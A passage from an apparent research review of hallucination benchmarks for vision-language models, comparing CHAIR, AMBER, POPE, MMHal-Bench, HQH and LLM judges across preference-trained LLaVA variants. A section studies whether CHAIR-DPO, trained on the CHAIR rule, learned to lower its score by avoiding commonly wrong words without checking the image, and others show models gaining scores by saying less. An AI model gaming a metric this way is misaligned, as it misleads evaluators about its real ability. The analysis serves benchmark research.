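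Caption length is a good stand-in for the number of objects named when one model writes both short and long captions. It can fail for a model that has learned to name fewer objects in the same number of words. LeHaCE's 12 models did not include the four that Lee tested, and fitting its line requires captions from several prompts, so it is still unknown how LeHaCE would score those four models.

### Why longer captions don't restore the lost objects

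If the trained models stopped too soon, they should name the missing objects when they write more. Lee tested this by adding a bias to the end token that made stopping less likely. The strongest bias, −10, divides the odds of stopping at each step by about 22,000. To exclude captions that ran on without end, the main result considers only biases at which fewer than 5% of captions reached the 512-token limit, and uses the one with the highest recall.

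| Model | Words per caption | Share of lost recall recovered | Added object mentions | Mentions of a new type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 93 → 98 | 2% | 93 | 6 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 78 → 117 | 9% | 989 | 38 |
| CSR | 75 → 90 | 4% | 529 | 19 |

CHAIR-DPO's captions became about 50% longer but recovered only 9% of their lost recall, because nearly all the added mentions were of objects the caption had already named. At the full bias of −10, RLAIF-V added a sentence about a bride and groom enjoying their cake at a party to a caption that already mentioned the people and the cake. On AMBER, the three models recovered somewhat more of their lost Cover, between 8% and 24%.

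LLaVA-1.5 can recognize some of the missing objects. For each of the three trained models, LLaVA-1.5's caption of the same image names 47% or 48% of the COCO objects that the trained model misses. Training has apparently made these objects less likely to appear anywhere in the caption, which is consistent with the lower probability that RLAIF-V gives to objects that are really there.

HA-DPO lost only 4.5 points of recall and can recover all of it, but 61% of its captions then reach the token limit. At that point its CHAIRi is 1.7 points better than the base model's, but its distinct-object rate is no better. The long captions repeat correct objects many times, which lowers CHAIRi by adding to its denominator without adding errors.

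Lee also used a program to put missing objects back into the captions. If the base model's caption named an object that the trained model's caption did not, and the base model had given the word a high enough probability, the program added a sentence such as "There is also a handbag in the image." On the second COCO set, this brought the recall of RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR to within a percentage point of the base model's 80.1%, but removed most of their advantage.

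| Model | Distinct-object rate before | After adding objects | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 8.4 | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 7.6 | 25.0 | 26.9 |
| CSR | 12.2 | 25.8 | 26.9 |

Only about 40% of the added objects were in the images. The additions are the base model's guesses, so the experiment can't show what RLAIF-V would have named if its training had also encouraged it to name more. It does show that LLaVA-1.5 gains the last few points of recall only by also naming many objects that aren't there, because the captions already include the objects that are easy to recognise.

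### The same trade-off in other methods

Decoding methods, which change how a trained model chooses its words without training it further, show a similar pattern. In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) applied six of them, including two of their own, to LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP. They call it "risk suppression" when a model makes fewer false claims by committing to less.

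Across the base model and the six methods on LLaVA-NeXT, they found that a higher share of COCO captions with a wrong object went with higher recall (a correlation of 0.73). On AMBER, the share of responses with a hallucination had a correlation of 0.70 with Cover. The same calculation on their scores for the other two models gives 0.90 and 0.79 on COCO, and 0.77 and 0.20 on AMBER. With only seven points each, a correlation below about 0.75 could be due to chance, and 0.20 is no evidence of a link. The pattern is clear on COCO but weaker on AMBER.

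However, two methods, CAAC and AFTER, reduced hallucination without naming fewer of the objects present. On LLaVA-NeXT, CAAC lowered the share of captions with a wrong object from 33.0% to 30.0% and left recall unchanged. On LLaVA-1.5, AFTER lowered AMBER's hallucination rate from 31.3% to 30.3% and raised Cover from 48.7% to 51.4%. But AFTER was tuned on AMBER data, so its AMBER result may be inflated.

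Their results also confirm that caption length is a poor guide to recall. On LLaVA-NeXT, AFTER produced the longest captions (216 tokens against the base model's 173) and the lowest share of captions with a wrong object, but its recall was 1.8 points below the base model's.

Both studies tested LLaVA-1.5 with the same prompt on 500 COCO images, though not the same 500, and the base model's scores are close (a CHAIRi of 14.8 in one and 14.4 in the other), so the methods can be roughly compared with early stopping. The decoding method CEI reaches a CHAIRi of 9.5 at a recall of 68.6%. Lee's base model reaches 7.7 at 67.9% when stopped early, and RLAIF-V reaches 3.4 at 68.4%. AFTER reaches 10.5 at 76.5%, about the same as early stopping, which reaches 10.6 at 76.4%. At least two of the six methods therefore seem no better than stopping the base model early, but RLAIF-V is clearly better.

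Coverage also falls in some of the newest preference-trained models, a type Fazli and colleagues did not test. *PEA-DPO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends DPO with a second comparison, which trains the model to give the correct response a higher probability when it sees the whole image than when part of the image is masked. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, this lowered CHAIR on AMBER's captions from 7.8% to 1.9%, while Cover fell from 51.0% to 46.7%.

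Feng and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but it is more than 4 points. It leaves PEA-DPO last in Cover, though first in CHAIR, among the nine trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B with AMBER scores in their comparison. Their scores for these nine give a rho of 0.80 between CHAIR and Cover, so models that invent fewer objects generally also name fewer real ones. For the 13-billion-parameter model, Cover fell by only one point, but that figure is doubtful because the paper lists identical AMBER scores for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter base models.

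The PEA-DPO paper also tries to rule out the explanation that its model hallucinates less only because it says less. It reports a recall of 52.3% for PEA-DPO on Object HalBench, compared with 54.5% for the rival method DAMA and 43.3% for OPA-DPO. PEA-DPO therefore leaves out fewer objects than OPA-DPO, but the paper doesn't give the base model's recall, so we can't tell how much of the gain over the base model comes from naming fewer objects.

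Two of the nine models lowered CHAIR without losing coverage. mDPO reduced CHAIR from 7.8% to 4.4% and raised Cover from 51.0% to 52.4%, and HALVA reduced CHAIR to 6.6% with a Cover of 53.0%. Lower CHAIR therefore often comes with lower coverage, but not always, even for LLaVA-1.5.

In the same comparison, Gemini-2.5-Pro, a commercial model from 2025, looks by far the worst of the three models if coverage is ignored. It names a wrong object in 75.1% of its AMBER captions, compared with 36.4% for LLaVA-1.5-7B without feedback training and 10.3% for PEA-DPO. But its Cover is 78.0%, compared with 46.7% for PEA-DPO. Some of the "wrong" objects may also be real ones that the annotators didn't list.

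### Whether saying less is a fault

Lower recall isn't necessarily bad for people reading the caption. Feng and colleagues argue that a slightly conservative model is more credible because it avoids uncertain claims, although they didn't test this with users. But *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, a 2026 paper that introduces a decoding method called SAFE, lists the loss of useful details as a possible harm in assistive and safety-critical uses.

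By a rough estimate from Lee's scores, the base model names about 2.4 correct types of object and 0.85 wrong ones per caption, while RLAIF-V names about 2.0 correct and 0.16 wrong. RLAIF-V gives up roughly one correct object for every two wrong ones it avoids, so its captions are better for anyone who minds an invented object at least half as much as a missing one. For CSR the threshold is higher, at about three quarters. Someone who wants to know everything in a room might give omissions more weight than that threshold allows, while the judges in the captioning contest that Rohrbach and colleagues cite would probably give them less.

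This is one reason to report hallucination rate and recall separately instead of combining them with a fixed weighting, as F1 does. Comparing models at equal recall also avoids choosing a weighting, but it measures how well a model separates real objects from invented ones, not which caption a reader would prefer.

### How far the evidence goes

Stopping early may not be the best way to make a model say less. When Lee asked the base model to describe the images briefly, it reached a recall of 79.0% with a CHAIRi of 11.5, compared with 13.2 for early stopping at the same recall. The difference wasn't significant on COCO, but a similar one on AMBER was. A better untrained policy could therefore reproduce more of the gains. But in an exploratory check that took the best of several such policies, the stopping shares on the first COCO set hardly changed, at 59%, 77% and 90% for RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO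 and CSR.

All the trained models share one base model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, and the main results all use one prompt and greedy decoding. The two COCO sets contain different images but come from the same collection. The scores cover only objects, not how accurately a model describes colours or positions. As in the POPE test, the intervals don't correct for the number of comparisons, so one or two of the significant results could be due to chance. The results come from a single preprint and need confirmation from another group.

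The stopping shares come from four models that already named fewer objects, so they may not be typical of preference training in general. The four don't include POVID, whose recall didn't fall. Its CHAIRi on the first COCO set was only 0.7 points better than the base model's, and 58.0% of its captions contained a wrong object, compared with 47.2% of the base model's. OPA-DPO is missing for technical reasons.

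Newer base models have not been tested at equal recall. In *Context Blindness in DPO*, Ko, Park and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2-VL-2B with a method called C²-DPO and report a 36% lower response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench. That rate ignores recall, so the reduction could come from better recognition or from naming fewer objects. Lee lists C²-DPO among the methods that could be compared at equal recall next.

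## Does it matter whether a rule or a language model does the scoring?

CHAIR and AMBER score captions with a program, while MMHal-Bench uses an LLM judge. A program always gives the same caption the same score, but it misses anything outside its object list. An LLM judge can flag any kind of error, but it can also misjudge an answer, especially if it can't see the picture.

### What a word list misses

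CHAIR doesn't count wrong colours or positions, or invented objects outside COCO's 80 types, such as a lighthouse. Teaching a model to get colours and positions right would therefore leave its CHAIR score unchanged.

Object HalBench adds a GPT model to the COCO annotations to detect more invented objects. Amirloo and colleagues found both tests very noisy. They argue that a better score depends heavily on which hallucinations a test can detect, not only on the model.

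The way the program counts objects also affects the ranking, because CHAIRi counts repeated mentions and the distinct-object rate doesn't. The table compares two of Lee's trained models on the same captions, in percent.

| Score (lower is better) | RLAIF-V | CHAIR-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| CHAIRi, COCO | 3.39 | 3.90 |
| Distinct-object rate, COCO | 7.4 | 7.3 |
| Captions with a wrong object, COCO | 14.8 | 14.0 |
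| CHAIR, AMBER | 3.04 | 3.12 |
| Distinct-object rate, AMBER | 5.1 | 5.1 |

RLAIF-V leads CHAIR-DPO on CHAIRi, but the two models are almost level when each object counts once per caption, and CHAIR-DPO has slightly fewer captions with a wrong object. By a rough estimate from Lee's averages, RLAIF-V mentions each invented object about 1.2 times in a caption and CHAIR-DPO about 1.5 times, which is enough to put RLAIF-V ahead on CHAIRi. The lead may still be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from 0.6 points in CHAIR-DPO's favour to 1.6 points in RLAIF-V's.

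OpenCHAIR drops CHAIR's fixed list of objects. A language model checks whether the image's reference caption supports each object in a description, so OpenCHAIR can catch an invented lighthouse. Both benchmarks ignore colours and positions.

An open vocabulary also makes the score depend more on the reference caption. If the caption leaves out a real object, the scorer may count a model's mention of it as an error. Yan and colleagues checked a random sample of OpenCHAIR's items by hand and found that about a quarter had a reference caption that contained an error or left out a key object. AMBER had about the same share of faulty captions, so a fixed object list doesn't avoid the problem either.

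### A model trained on the rule

CHAIR-DPO uses the CHAIR rule to make its training data. Of two descriptions of the same image, the one with the lower CHAIR score becomes the chosen response. A model trained this way could learn to lower its CHAIR score without describing images any better, so its scores on other tests are informative.

Some of the improvement carries over to AMBER's captions, where Lee found that CHAIR-DPO lowered CHAIR from 7.5% to 3.1%. AMBER has a longer object list than COCO, so the model must have learned more than how to avoid mistakes with COCO's 80 object types. But the model's Cover score also fell, as it did for all four trained models.

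CHAIR-DPO did no better than its base model on closed questions. Its small loss on POPE comes from its lower yes ratio. On MMStar, a 1,500-question multiple-choice test of general ability, its accuracy was 0.2 points below the base model's, well within the margin of error.

Lee also tested whether the improvement depends on the image. The base model's captions of 500 images contain 3,177 mentions of real objects and 534 of invented ones. For each mention, Lee measured how much training had changed the log-probability of the object's first token. Lee then repeated the measurement with a different photograph in the prompt, keeping the captions and the real or invented labels the same.

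If a trained model relies on the image to tell real objects from invented ones, the gap between the two should shrink when the model is shown the wrong photograph. The table gives the average changes in natural logarithms.

| Model | Real objects | Invented objects | Gap | Gap with the wrong image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | −2.70 | −6.92 | 4.21 | 0.85 |
| CHAIR-DPO | −0.03 | −0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
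| CSR | +0.05 | −0.27 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| HA-DPO | −0.03 | −0.11 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

For CHAIR-DPO, a change of −0.55 means that the probability of a typical invented object fell by about 40%, while the probability of real objects hardly fell. The gap is the same when the model is shown the wrong photograph. CHAIR-DPO seems to have learned which words are often wrong in captions like these, such as objects that usually appear together, rather than to check them more carefully against the picture.

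Most of RLAIF-V's gap disappears with the wrong photograph, so its training made it more sensitive to the image. The test covers only objects that the base model mentioned. Even so, these two models differ by half a point on CHAIRi, and the score doesn't reflect that one depends on the image far more than the other.

### How MMHal-Bench arrives at a rating

MMHal-Bench's text-only GPT-4 judge works from a list of the objects in the photograph and a human-written reference answer. Its rating from 0 to 6 combines two judgements:

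$$\text{rating} = 3 \times (1 - h) + u$$

Here *h* is 1 if the judge finds a hallucination and 0 if it doesn't, and *u* is how informative the answer is. An answer without a hallucination gets 3 to 6 points, and an answer with one gets 0 to 2.

The judge's decision on whether an answer contains a hallucination therefore has a large effect on that answer's rating. If the judge reverses that decision for one answer but still rates it as equally informative, the answer's rating changes by 3 points and the average over 96 questions changes by about 0.03.

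The judge can receive too little text to score an answer reliably. In an example from Amirloo and colleagues, the question is how many people are in the picture. The reference answer is four, and the object list includes "Girl", "Person", "Dog" and "Human hair". A trained model correctly answered that there were four people: a man, a woman and two children. The judge marked this as a hallucination and gave it 1 point. Neither the reference nor the list mentions a man or a woman, so the judge could not confirm that detail.

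The judge can also miss an error. Another question asks the model to compare two views of a backpack, one of the inside and one of the outside. The model described a top view and a side view, although there was no side view. The judge found no hallucination and gave the answer 4 points.

When Amirloo and colleagues compared two models' results by hand, they disagreed with the judge in 21 of 96 cases. They found that the judge made errors in both directions and often underestimated how helpful an answer was. Some of these errors may come from the benchmark's data, because Yan and colleagues found a problem with the question or the reference answer in about a fifth of the items they checked.

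Mistakes like these matter more because they don't affect all models equally. A text-only judge has more chances to make them when a model adds correct details, so training that makes answers more detailed could lower a model's rating without adding any errors.

### The same models under a judge that sees the image

To reduce these errors, Amirloo and colleagues made a version called MMHALBench-V, with the same questions and grading instructions but GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-4o receives the photograph as well as the reference answer and the object list. The table gives the average ratings of their LLaVA-1.6 models under both judges, with each model's gain over the base model. The last row is their own method, BDHS.

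| Training data | Text-only GPT-4 | Gain | GPT-4o with the image | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.95 | – | 2.75 | – |
| VLFeedback, all 80,000 | 2.96 | +0.01 | 2.99 | +0.24 |
| POVID, all 17,000 | 3.16 | +0.21 | 3.07 | +0.32 |
| RLHF-V, all 5,700 | 3.15 | +0.20 | 3.26 | +0.51 |
| VLFeedback, 5,000 | 2.92 | −0.03 | 3.00 | +0.25 |
| POVID, 5,000 | 2.93 | −0.02 | 2.93 | +0.18 |
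| RLHF-V, 5,000 | 3.25 | +0.30 | 3.35 | +0.60 |
| BDHS, 5,000 | 2.61 | −0.34 | 2.71 | −0.04 |

The new judge, which sees the image, changes two conclusions. With the full datasets, POVID is just ahead of RLHF-V under the text-only judge but clearly behind it under the new one. VLFeedback brings no gain under the text-only judge but a clear gain under the new one.

The reversal between POVID and RLHF-V rests on small differences. POVID's lead of 0.01 under the text-only judge amounts to about one rating point on one of the 96 questions, so that judge rated the two models effectively equal. RLHF-V's lead of 0.19 under the other judge amounts to about 18 rating points, or six changed verdicts. That is also close to the noise, since each average rating has a rerun error of about 0.15, which gives the difference between two averages an error of about 0.2. The comparison with 5,000 examples each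 is more reliable, and there RLHF-V leads POVID under both judges, by 0.32 and 0.42.

The change for VLFeedback comes mostly from the base model, whose rating falls by 0.20 when the judge sees the image. No trained model in the table changes by more than about 0.1. Amirloo and colleagues also give this base model ratings of 3.06 and 2.71. With those ratings, training on VLFeedback makes the model 0.10 worse under one judge and 0.28 better under the other. The larger untrained models of the same family, with 13 and 34 billion parameters, lose only about 0.05 with the new judge. The text-only judge may have overrated the smaller model more than the larger ones, though noise could explain part of the difference.

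The two judges agree better on the order of the trained models. Rho between the judges is 0.87 across the seven in the table and the four that Amirloo and colleagues trained on altered versions of VLFeedback. The base model ranks eighth of the twelve models under the text-only judge and eleventh under the other. The choice of judge therefore matters most for deciding whether training helped at all, which is the question papers on AI feedback usually address.

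Many published comparisons also rest on margins that a different judge could easily reverse. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a decoding method that weakens the influence of text inside LLaVA-1.5-7B where text and image push a word's probability in opposite directions. They also tested two versions that each keep half of the method. The first had fewer captions with a wrong object than the second (34.7% against 35.2%), but the second had a higher MMHal-Bench rating (2.62 against 2.54).

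The rule and the judge therefore give different versions the better score, but both gaps are too small to mean much. The full method improves much more clearly on the untreated model. The share of captions with a wrong object fell from 52.8% to 34.2%, and the rating rose from 2.23 to 2.69.

### Changing the judge in other tests

Two papers from 2026 changed the judge in tests of text-only language models. *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026) describes a system that revises an answer in stages, and re-scored 930 outputs with three judges: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen 3 8B. On a subset of difficult prompts, one score rose between the first and third stages by 0.378 under the original judge, 0.274 under Gemma 4 and 0.200 under Qwen 3. The score improved under every judge, but the largest gain was almost twice the smallest. The new judges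 also used rewritten instructions, so the judge model may not account for all of the difference.

*Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to edit test items until they produce worse hallucinations, and a judge to score the severity. With Mistral-7B as both the tested model and the editor, claims that the source text doesn't support had an average severity of 62.2 when LLaMA-3B was the judge and 73.3 when Qwen2.5-7B was. For claims that contradict the source, the two judges' average scores were almost identical, at 56.1 and 56.7. Every judge scored the hallucinations as more severe after editing.

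In both papers, large effects kept their direction when the judge changed, but their size often changed. If vision-language models behave similarly, a clear gain on MMHal-Bench should still appear with another judge, but ratings from papers that use different judges can't be compared directly. Small gains are less likely to appear with another judge, as the results for VLFeedback show.

### Counting false claims instead of grading

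Yan and colleagues think part of the problem is that language models cannot yet grade the severity of hallucinations as consistently as people do. They ran GAVIE, another benchmark with an LLM judge, twice with different random seeds. One version of InstructBLIP came second in one run and was not in the top five in the other, although some of this change may come from the models' answers rather than the grades.

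Their own benchmark, HQH, has 4,000 questions about photographs, 500 for each of eight types, including existence, count, colour and spatial relations. A language model wrote the questions and correct answers from existing image annotations, and people then removed the faulty ones. The judge is GPT-4o without the image, and it has two tasks. It first decides whether the main answer means the same as the correct one. It then counts any additional claims that contradict the image. This gives three scores for *N* responses:

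$$\text{Main} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} m_i \qquad \text{Extra} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} e_i \qquad \text{Overall} = \frac{\text{responses with } m_i = 1 \text{ or } e_i > 0}{N}$$

Here *mᵢ* is 1 if the main answer of response *i* is wrong and 0 if it is right, and *eᵢ* is the number of extra false claims. Lower is better on all three scores.

| Model | Main answer wrong | Extra false claims per response | Any hallucination |
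|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 0.22 | 37.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 32.0% | 0.25 | 40.0% |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 40.1% | 0.04 | 40.3% |
| GLM-4V-9B | 32.1% | 0.44 | 42.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.1% | 0.27 | 57.4% |

GLM-4V-9B gives the right main answer eight percentage points more often than Qwen-VL-7B, but it adds about eleven times as many false claims and ends up slightly worse overall. A developer would need to fix different things in the two models, which is clear from the separate scores but would not be from a single grade.

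Making two simple decisions should also be easier for a judge than giving a grade from 0 to 6. This fits RLAIF-V, whose labeller was much more accurate on single claims than on whole answers. HQH's scores also matched human readers' verdicts more closely than MMHal-Bench's did.

HQH gives no credit for useful detail, a weakness that MMHal-Bench partly avoids. When Yan and colleagues added a marker to MiniGPT-V2's prompts telling it to answer a visual question, its extra false claims fell from 0.68 to 0.04 per response, and its overall hallucination rate fell from 76.0% to 62.2%. The share of wrong main answers fell only from 67.5% to 62.2%, so more than half of the improvement in the overall rate came from the model adding less to its answers. HQH could therefore have the same weakness as CHAIRi when it scores a model that training has made more cautious.

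### Should the judge see the image?

Yan and colleagues chose not to give their judge the image, citing an earlier study which found that language models with detailed descriptions of an image can judge better than vision-language models that look at the image directly. Amirloo and colleagues gave their judge the image because their text-only judge made many mistakes, and they found that the version with the image came closer to human judgement.

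The two positions are compatible if what matters is the quality of the text given to the judge. The study that Yan and colleagues cite used detailed descriptions. MMHal-Bench gives its judge a reference answer and a list of words such as "Mammal" and "Human head", which doesn't identify the four people. HQH's main score depends less on such details, because the judge only has to compare an answer with a correct one that people have checked. For the extra claims, however, the judge can recognise an error only if its text describes that part of the picture, so other false details would go uncounted, as the backpack's side view did on MMHal-Bench.

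A judge that sees the image can misinterpret it. GPT-4o, the judge in MMHALBench-V, hallucinated in 37% of its own responses on the HQH benchmark. Its error rate as a judge is probably lower, because checking a claim against a reference answer is easier than answering without one.

Judges that can see the image also differ in quality. When Amirloo and colleagues had two versions of LLaVA-1.6 pick the better response in each RLHF-V pair, the 34-billion-parameter version agreed with the dataset's preference 93.9% of the time and the 7-billion-parameter version 81.9%. Showing the image to a weak judge might not improve its verdicts much.

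The case for showing the judge the image is stronger for MMHal-Bench because its text is so sparse. How much the image itself helps is still unclear. MMHALBench-V added the image and changed the judge from GPT-4 to GPT-4o at the same time, so a better language model may account for some of the difference. Having GPT-4o rate the same answers with and without the images would separate the two effects, and it would cost little with only 96 questions per model.

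## Do benchmarks that count different kinds of error favour different models?

Some benchmarks count only wrong objects, while others also count wrong colours or positions. The kinds of error a benchmark counts could therefore change how the models rank.

This cause has less controlled evidence than the others. Lee adjusted a base model to answer "yes" as rarely as a trained model, or to name as few objects. None of the studies discussed so far includes a similar experiment that changes only the kind of error counted. Such an experiment is hard to run because most of the benchmarks also differ in format.

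| Benchmark | What the model writes | Errors counted |
|---|---|---|
| POPE | "yes" or "no" | objects |
| AMBER questions | "yes" or "no" | objects (35% of questions), attributes (54%), relations (12%) |
| CHAIR, Object HalBench, AMBER captions | a description | objects |
| MMHal-Bench | an open answer | any kind |
| HQH | an open answer | objects, attributes, scenes, extra false claims |

AMBER's captions and questions differ in both format and the kind of error they count. In Lu and colleagues' comparison, SIMA came first on the questions and eighth on the captions, and either difference could have been responsible. POPE has the same format as AMBER's questions, but the two use different images and different shares of "yes" questions, and they define F1 in opposite ways.

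### HQH's scores by kind of error

HQH comes closest to a fair test because all its questions are open-ended and the same judge scores the answers. Yan and colleagues report the share of wrong main answers for three groups of questions: objects (existence and counting), attributes (colour and action) and scenes (spatial relations, comparisons, surroundings and text). The table gives these percentages for some of the models.

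| Model | Objects | Attributes | Scenes | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emu2-Chat | 34.9 | 35.6 | 59.4 | 47.3 |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 52.6 | 30.6 | 38.6 | 40.1 |
| GLM-4V-9B | 32.7 | 25.0 | 35.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT-4o | 30.9 | 22.6 | 39.2 | 33.0 |
| Shikra-7B | 47.4 | 39.1 | 66.3 | 54.8 |
| Shikra-7B with a question marker | 52.5 | 34.2 | 55.9 | 49.6 |

Emu2-Chat beats Qwen-VL-7B by 18 points on questions about objects but loses by 5 on attributes and 21 on scenes. The object and attribute groups have 1,000 questions each, so the sampling error of a gap between two models is about 2 points, and even the 5-point gap is probably real.

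The overall winner therefore depends on the mix of questions. Object questions make up a quarter of HQH, and Qwen-VL-7B does better overall than Emu2-Chat. If object questions made up more than about 47%, with the other questions in the same proportions to each other, Emu2-Chat would do better.

GLM-4V-9B and GPT-4o are much closer. GPT-4o is slightly better on objects and attributes, and GLM-4V-9B is better on scenes. GLM-4V-9B leads overall only because half of the questions are about scenes. If the three groups are weighted equally, both models are at about 31%. When extra false claims are counted, GPT-4o leads by about 5 points.

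Despite these cases, most models rank about the same in all three groups. Across all 30 entries in Yan and colleagues' results, Spearman's rho, calculated here from the published rates, is 0.89 between objects and attributes, 0.84 between objects and scenes, and 0.96 between attributes and scenes. Among the ten entries with the lowest overall hallucination rates, the correlations fall to 0.44, 0.38 and 0.78 respectively.

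The kind of error seems to matter more when the models are similar in quality, as versions of one base model usually are. But with ten entries, a rho below about 0.65 could be due to chance, and picking models by their overall score tends to weaken these correlations anyway.

Yan and colleagues chose popular models, not models trained on AI feedback. As with Kaul and colleagues' models, other differences between the models could explain these results. The two Shikra rows in the table are more informative because they have the same weights and differ only in a marker in the prompt, like the one MiniGPT-V2 received. With the marker, Shikra makes fewer errors on attributes and scenes, but its error rate on objects is about 5 points higher. A benchmark for objects and a benchmark for attributes would therefore disagree about whether the marker helps. Preference training could plausibly have a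 similar effect, but these results don't test that.

### AMBER's questions and models trained on AI feedback

AMBER labels each question as about existence, an attribute or a relation, so a paper could report a separate score for each type. Yu and colleagues report only overall accuracy and F1 for the trained models they compare, and Zou and colleagues used only AMBER's captioning task. Their results therefore can't show whether the trained models rank differently on different types of question.

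The overall scores offer some evidence. The table gives scores, in percent, for three models trained from LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first two columns are hallucination rates, where lower is better. The last two are calculated here from Yu and colleagues' accuracy and F1.

| Model | Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench | AMBER accuracy | "No" questions right | "Yes" questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.5 | 63.5 | 73.5 | 69 | 82 |
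| HA-DPO | 39.9 | 60.4 | 75.2 | 74 | 78 |
| POVID | 48.1 | 56.2 | 82.9 | 89 | 71 |
| RLAIF-V | 10.5 | 32.3 | 76.8 | 95 | 41 |

POVID is the worst of the three trained models on Object HalBench and the best on AMBER's questions. The kinds of error involved might explain this. GPT-4V inserted wrong attributes and relations into POVID's rejected responses, and about two thirds of AMBER's questions are about these.

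Question format can explain the same result, however. AMBER's F1 treats "no" as the positive answer. If *N* is the share of all questions that a model correctly answers "no", and *E* is the share it gets wrong, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2N}{2N+E} \qquad \text{so} \qquad N = \frac{F_1 E}{2(1-F_1)}$$

RLAIF-V has an accuracy of 76.8% and an F1 of 84.5, so *E* is 0.232 and *N* is 0.632. About two thirds of the questions have "no" as the right answer, and RLAIF-V gets about 95% of them right. Its correct "yes" answers make up 0.768 − 0.632 = 0.136 of all questions, so it gets about 41% of the "yes" questions right.

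RLAIF-V's accuracy rises only slightly because a large gain on "no" questions is offset by a large loss on "yes" questions. It beats POVID on "no" questions but trails it by 30 points on "yes" questions. POVID could lead on AMBER entirely because it answers "yes" more often, whatever the questions are about.

Two results still suggest that the kind of error matters. RLAIF-V's drop on "yes" questions is about three times as large on AMBER as in Lee's test on POPE's adversarial set, which covers only objects. RLAIF-V may therefore be more biased towards answering "no" about attributes and relations than about objects. POVID answered "yes" more often than its base model on POPE, but it answered fewer of AMBER's "yes" questions correctly. Different images and prompts could also produce these differences, so neither result is strong evidence.

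RefoMB, a benchmark by Yu and colleagues, uses the same format for every task and reports scores by task. Models answer open-ended questions, and GPT-4 compares each answer with GPT-4V's, using a detailed description of the image. The tasks include reading text and reasoning about relations.

The ranking of methods does change between these tasks. On relations, VCD, a decoding method, had a lower win rate against GPT-4V on trustworthiness than Less-is-more, a training method that uses no feedback data (7.1% against 28.6%, counting a tie as half a win). On text, VCD had the higher win rate (22.7% against 13.6%). But the development set has only 14 relation questions and 11 text questions, so the gaps are equivalent to three wins on relations and one on text.

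### Errors in imaginative writing

A story about a photograph can include things the photograph doesn't show, and CHAIR would count all of them as hallucinations. In *VOPE*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate deliberate invention from error. They had models write captions, inferences and stories about 5,000 COCO images. A program extracted the objects from each text, and the model that wrote it then had to answer whether each object was in the image.

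This gives two error rates: Hal-D, the share of affirmed objects that are absent from the photograph, and Hal-I, the share of denied objects that are present. If a story mentions a toy that isn't in the photograph and the model later answers that there is no toy, neither rate counts an error. If a story mentions books that are in the photograph and the model then denies them, Hal-I goes up.

Long and colleagues applied five methods for reducing hallucination to LLaVA-1.5. All five change how the model generates text and none uses AI feedback, so the results are only indirect evidence about preference training. The table gives results, in percent, for the three methods that lowered Hal-D. The last column is the share of a story's objects that the model denies.

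| Method | Captions, Hal-D | Captions, Hal-I | Stories, Hal-D | Stories, Hal-I | Objects denied in stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 17.0 | 19.6 | 13.6 | 8.1 |
| HALC | 17.4 | 17.0 | 17.6 | 15.1 | 8.4 |
| VCD | 17.3 | 20.6 | 17.7 | 19.1 | 11.5 |
| VTI | 9.3 | 38.9 | 12.1 | 25.5 | 6.4 |

VTI has the best Hal-D and the worst Hal-I of the five methods, in both stories and captions. Long and colleagues conclude that existing methods have little effect on hallucination in imaginative tasks. That holds for Hal-I, which no method clearly lowered. But Hal-D fell almost as much in stories as in captions with every method except VTI, which lowered it less in stories than in captions, though still by a large amount.

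Hal-I also exaggerates the harm because it is calculated only over the few objects the model denies. Without any method, the model denies 8.1% of a story's objects and is wrong about 13.6% of those, or about 1.1 objects in every 100. VTI raises this to about 1.6. In captions, wrong denials stay at 1.2 per 100 objects, and Hal-I more than doubles only because VTI leaves fewer correct denials. But VTI lowers the total of both kinds of error in stories from about 19 to 13 per 100 objects.

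Hal-I also depends on the wording of the follow-up question. Long and colleagues repeated the test on four models with a stricter question, asking whether the object was "physically depicted". LLaVA-1.5's Hal-I in stories rose from 18.8% to 44.5%, moving the model from second place to last, while Qwen3-VL's fell from 30.5% to 22.8%. So the models' ranking on this kind of error changes with the format of the question, the same problem as with AMBER.

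### Text in images

Zou and colleagues found conflicting results on two text-reading benchmarks that use different kinds of images. TextHalu-Bench uses text in everyday scenes, including partly hidden words and unusual fonts. It scores models on finding the text (spotting) and answering questions about it (understanding). KIE-HVQA uses documents such as identity cards and invoices, with added blur, hidden areas or low contrast. Scores in the table are percentages, and higher is better.

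| Training | TextHalu accuracy | TextHalu spotting (F1) | TextHalu understanding (F1) | KIE-HVQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9 | 19.4 | 33.2 | 43.5 |
| DPO | 65.2 | 20.3 | 35.0 | 29.0 |
| mDPO | 66.2 | 21.2 | 34.3 | 27.8 |
| CHiP | 65.9 | 21.7 | 35.6 | 28.4 |
| OPPO | 66.3 | 21.4 | 34.9 | 31.6 |

TextHalu-Bench and KIE-HVQA both test for errors about text, but they rank the methods differently. mDPO is second on TextHalu-Bench's accuracy but last on KIE-HVQA. CHiP leads on both of TextHalu-Bench's F1 scores but is third on KIE-HVQA. So knowing that a benchmark tests text isn't enough to predict which method will do best on it. The type of document and the length of the prompt may matter more.

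The training data doesn't obviously explain the drop on KIE-HVQA. Zou and colleagues mixed preference pairs from RLAIF-V with pairs they made from TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. The training therefore included reading text, but the models still got worse at reading documents.

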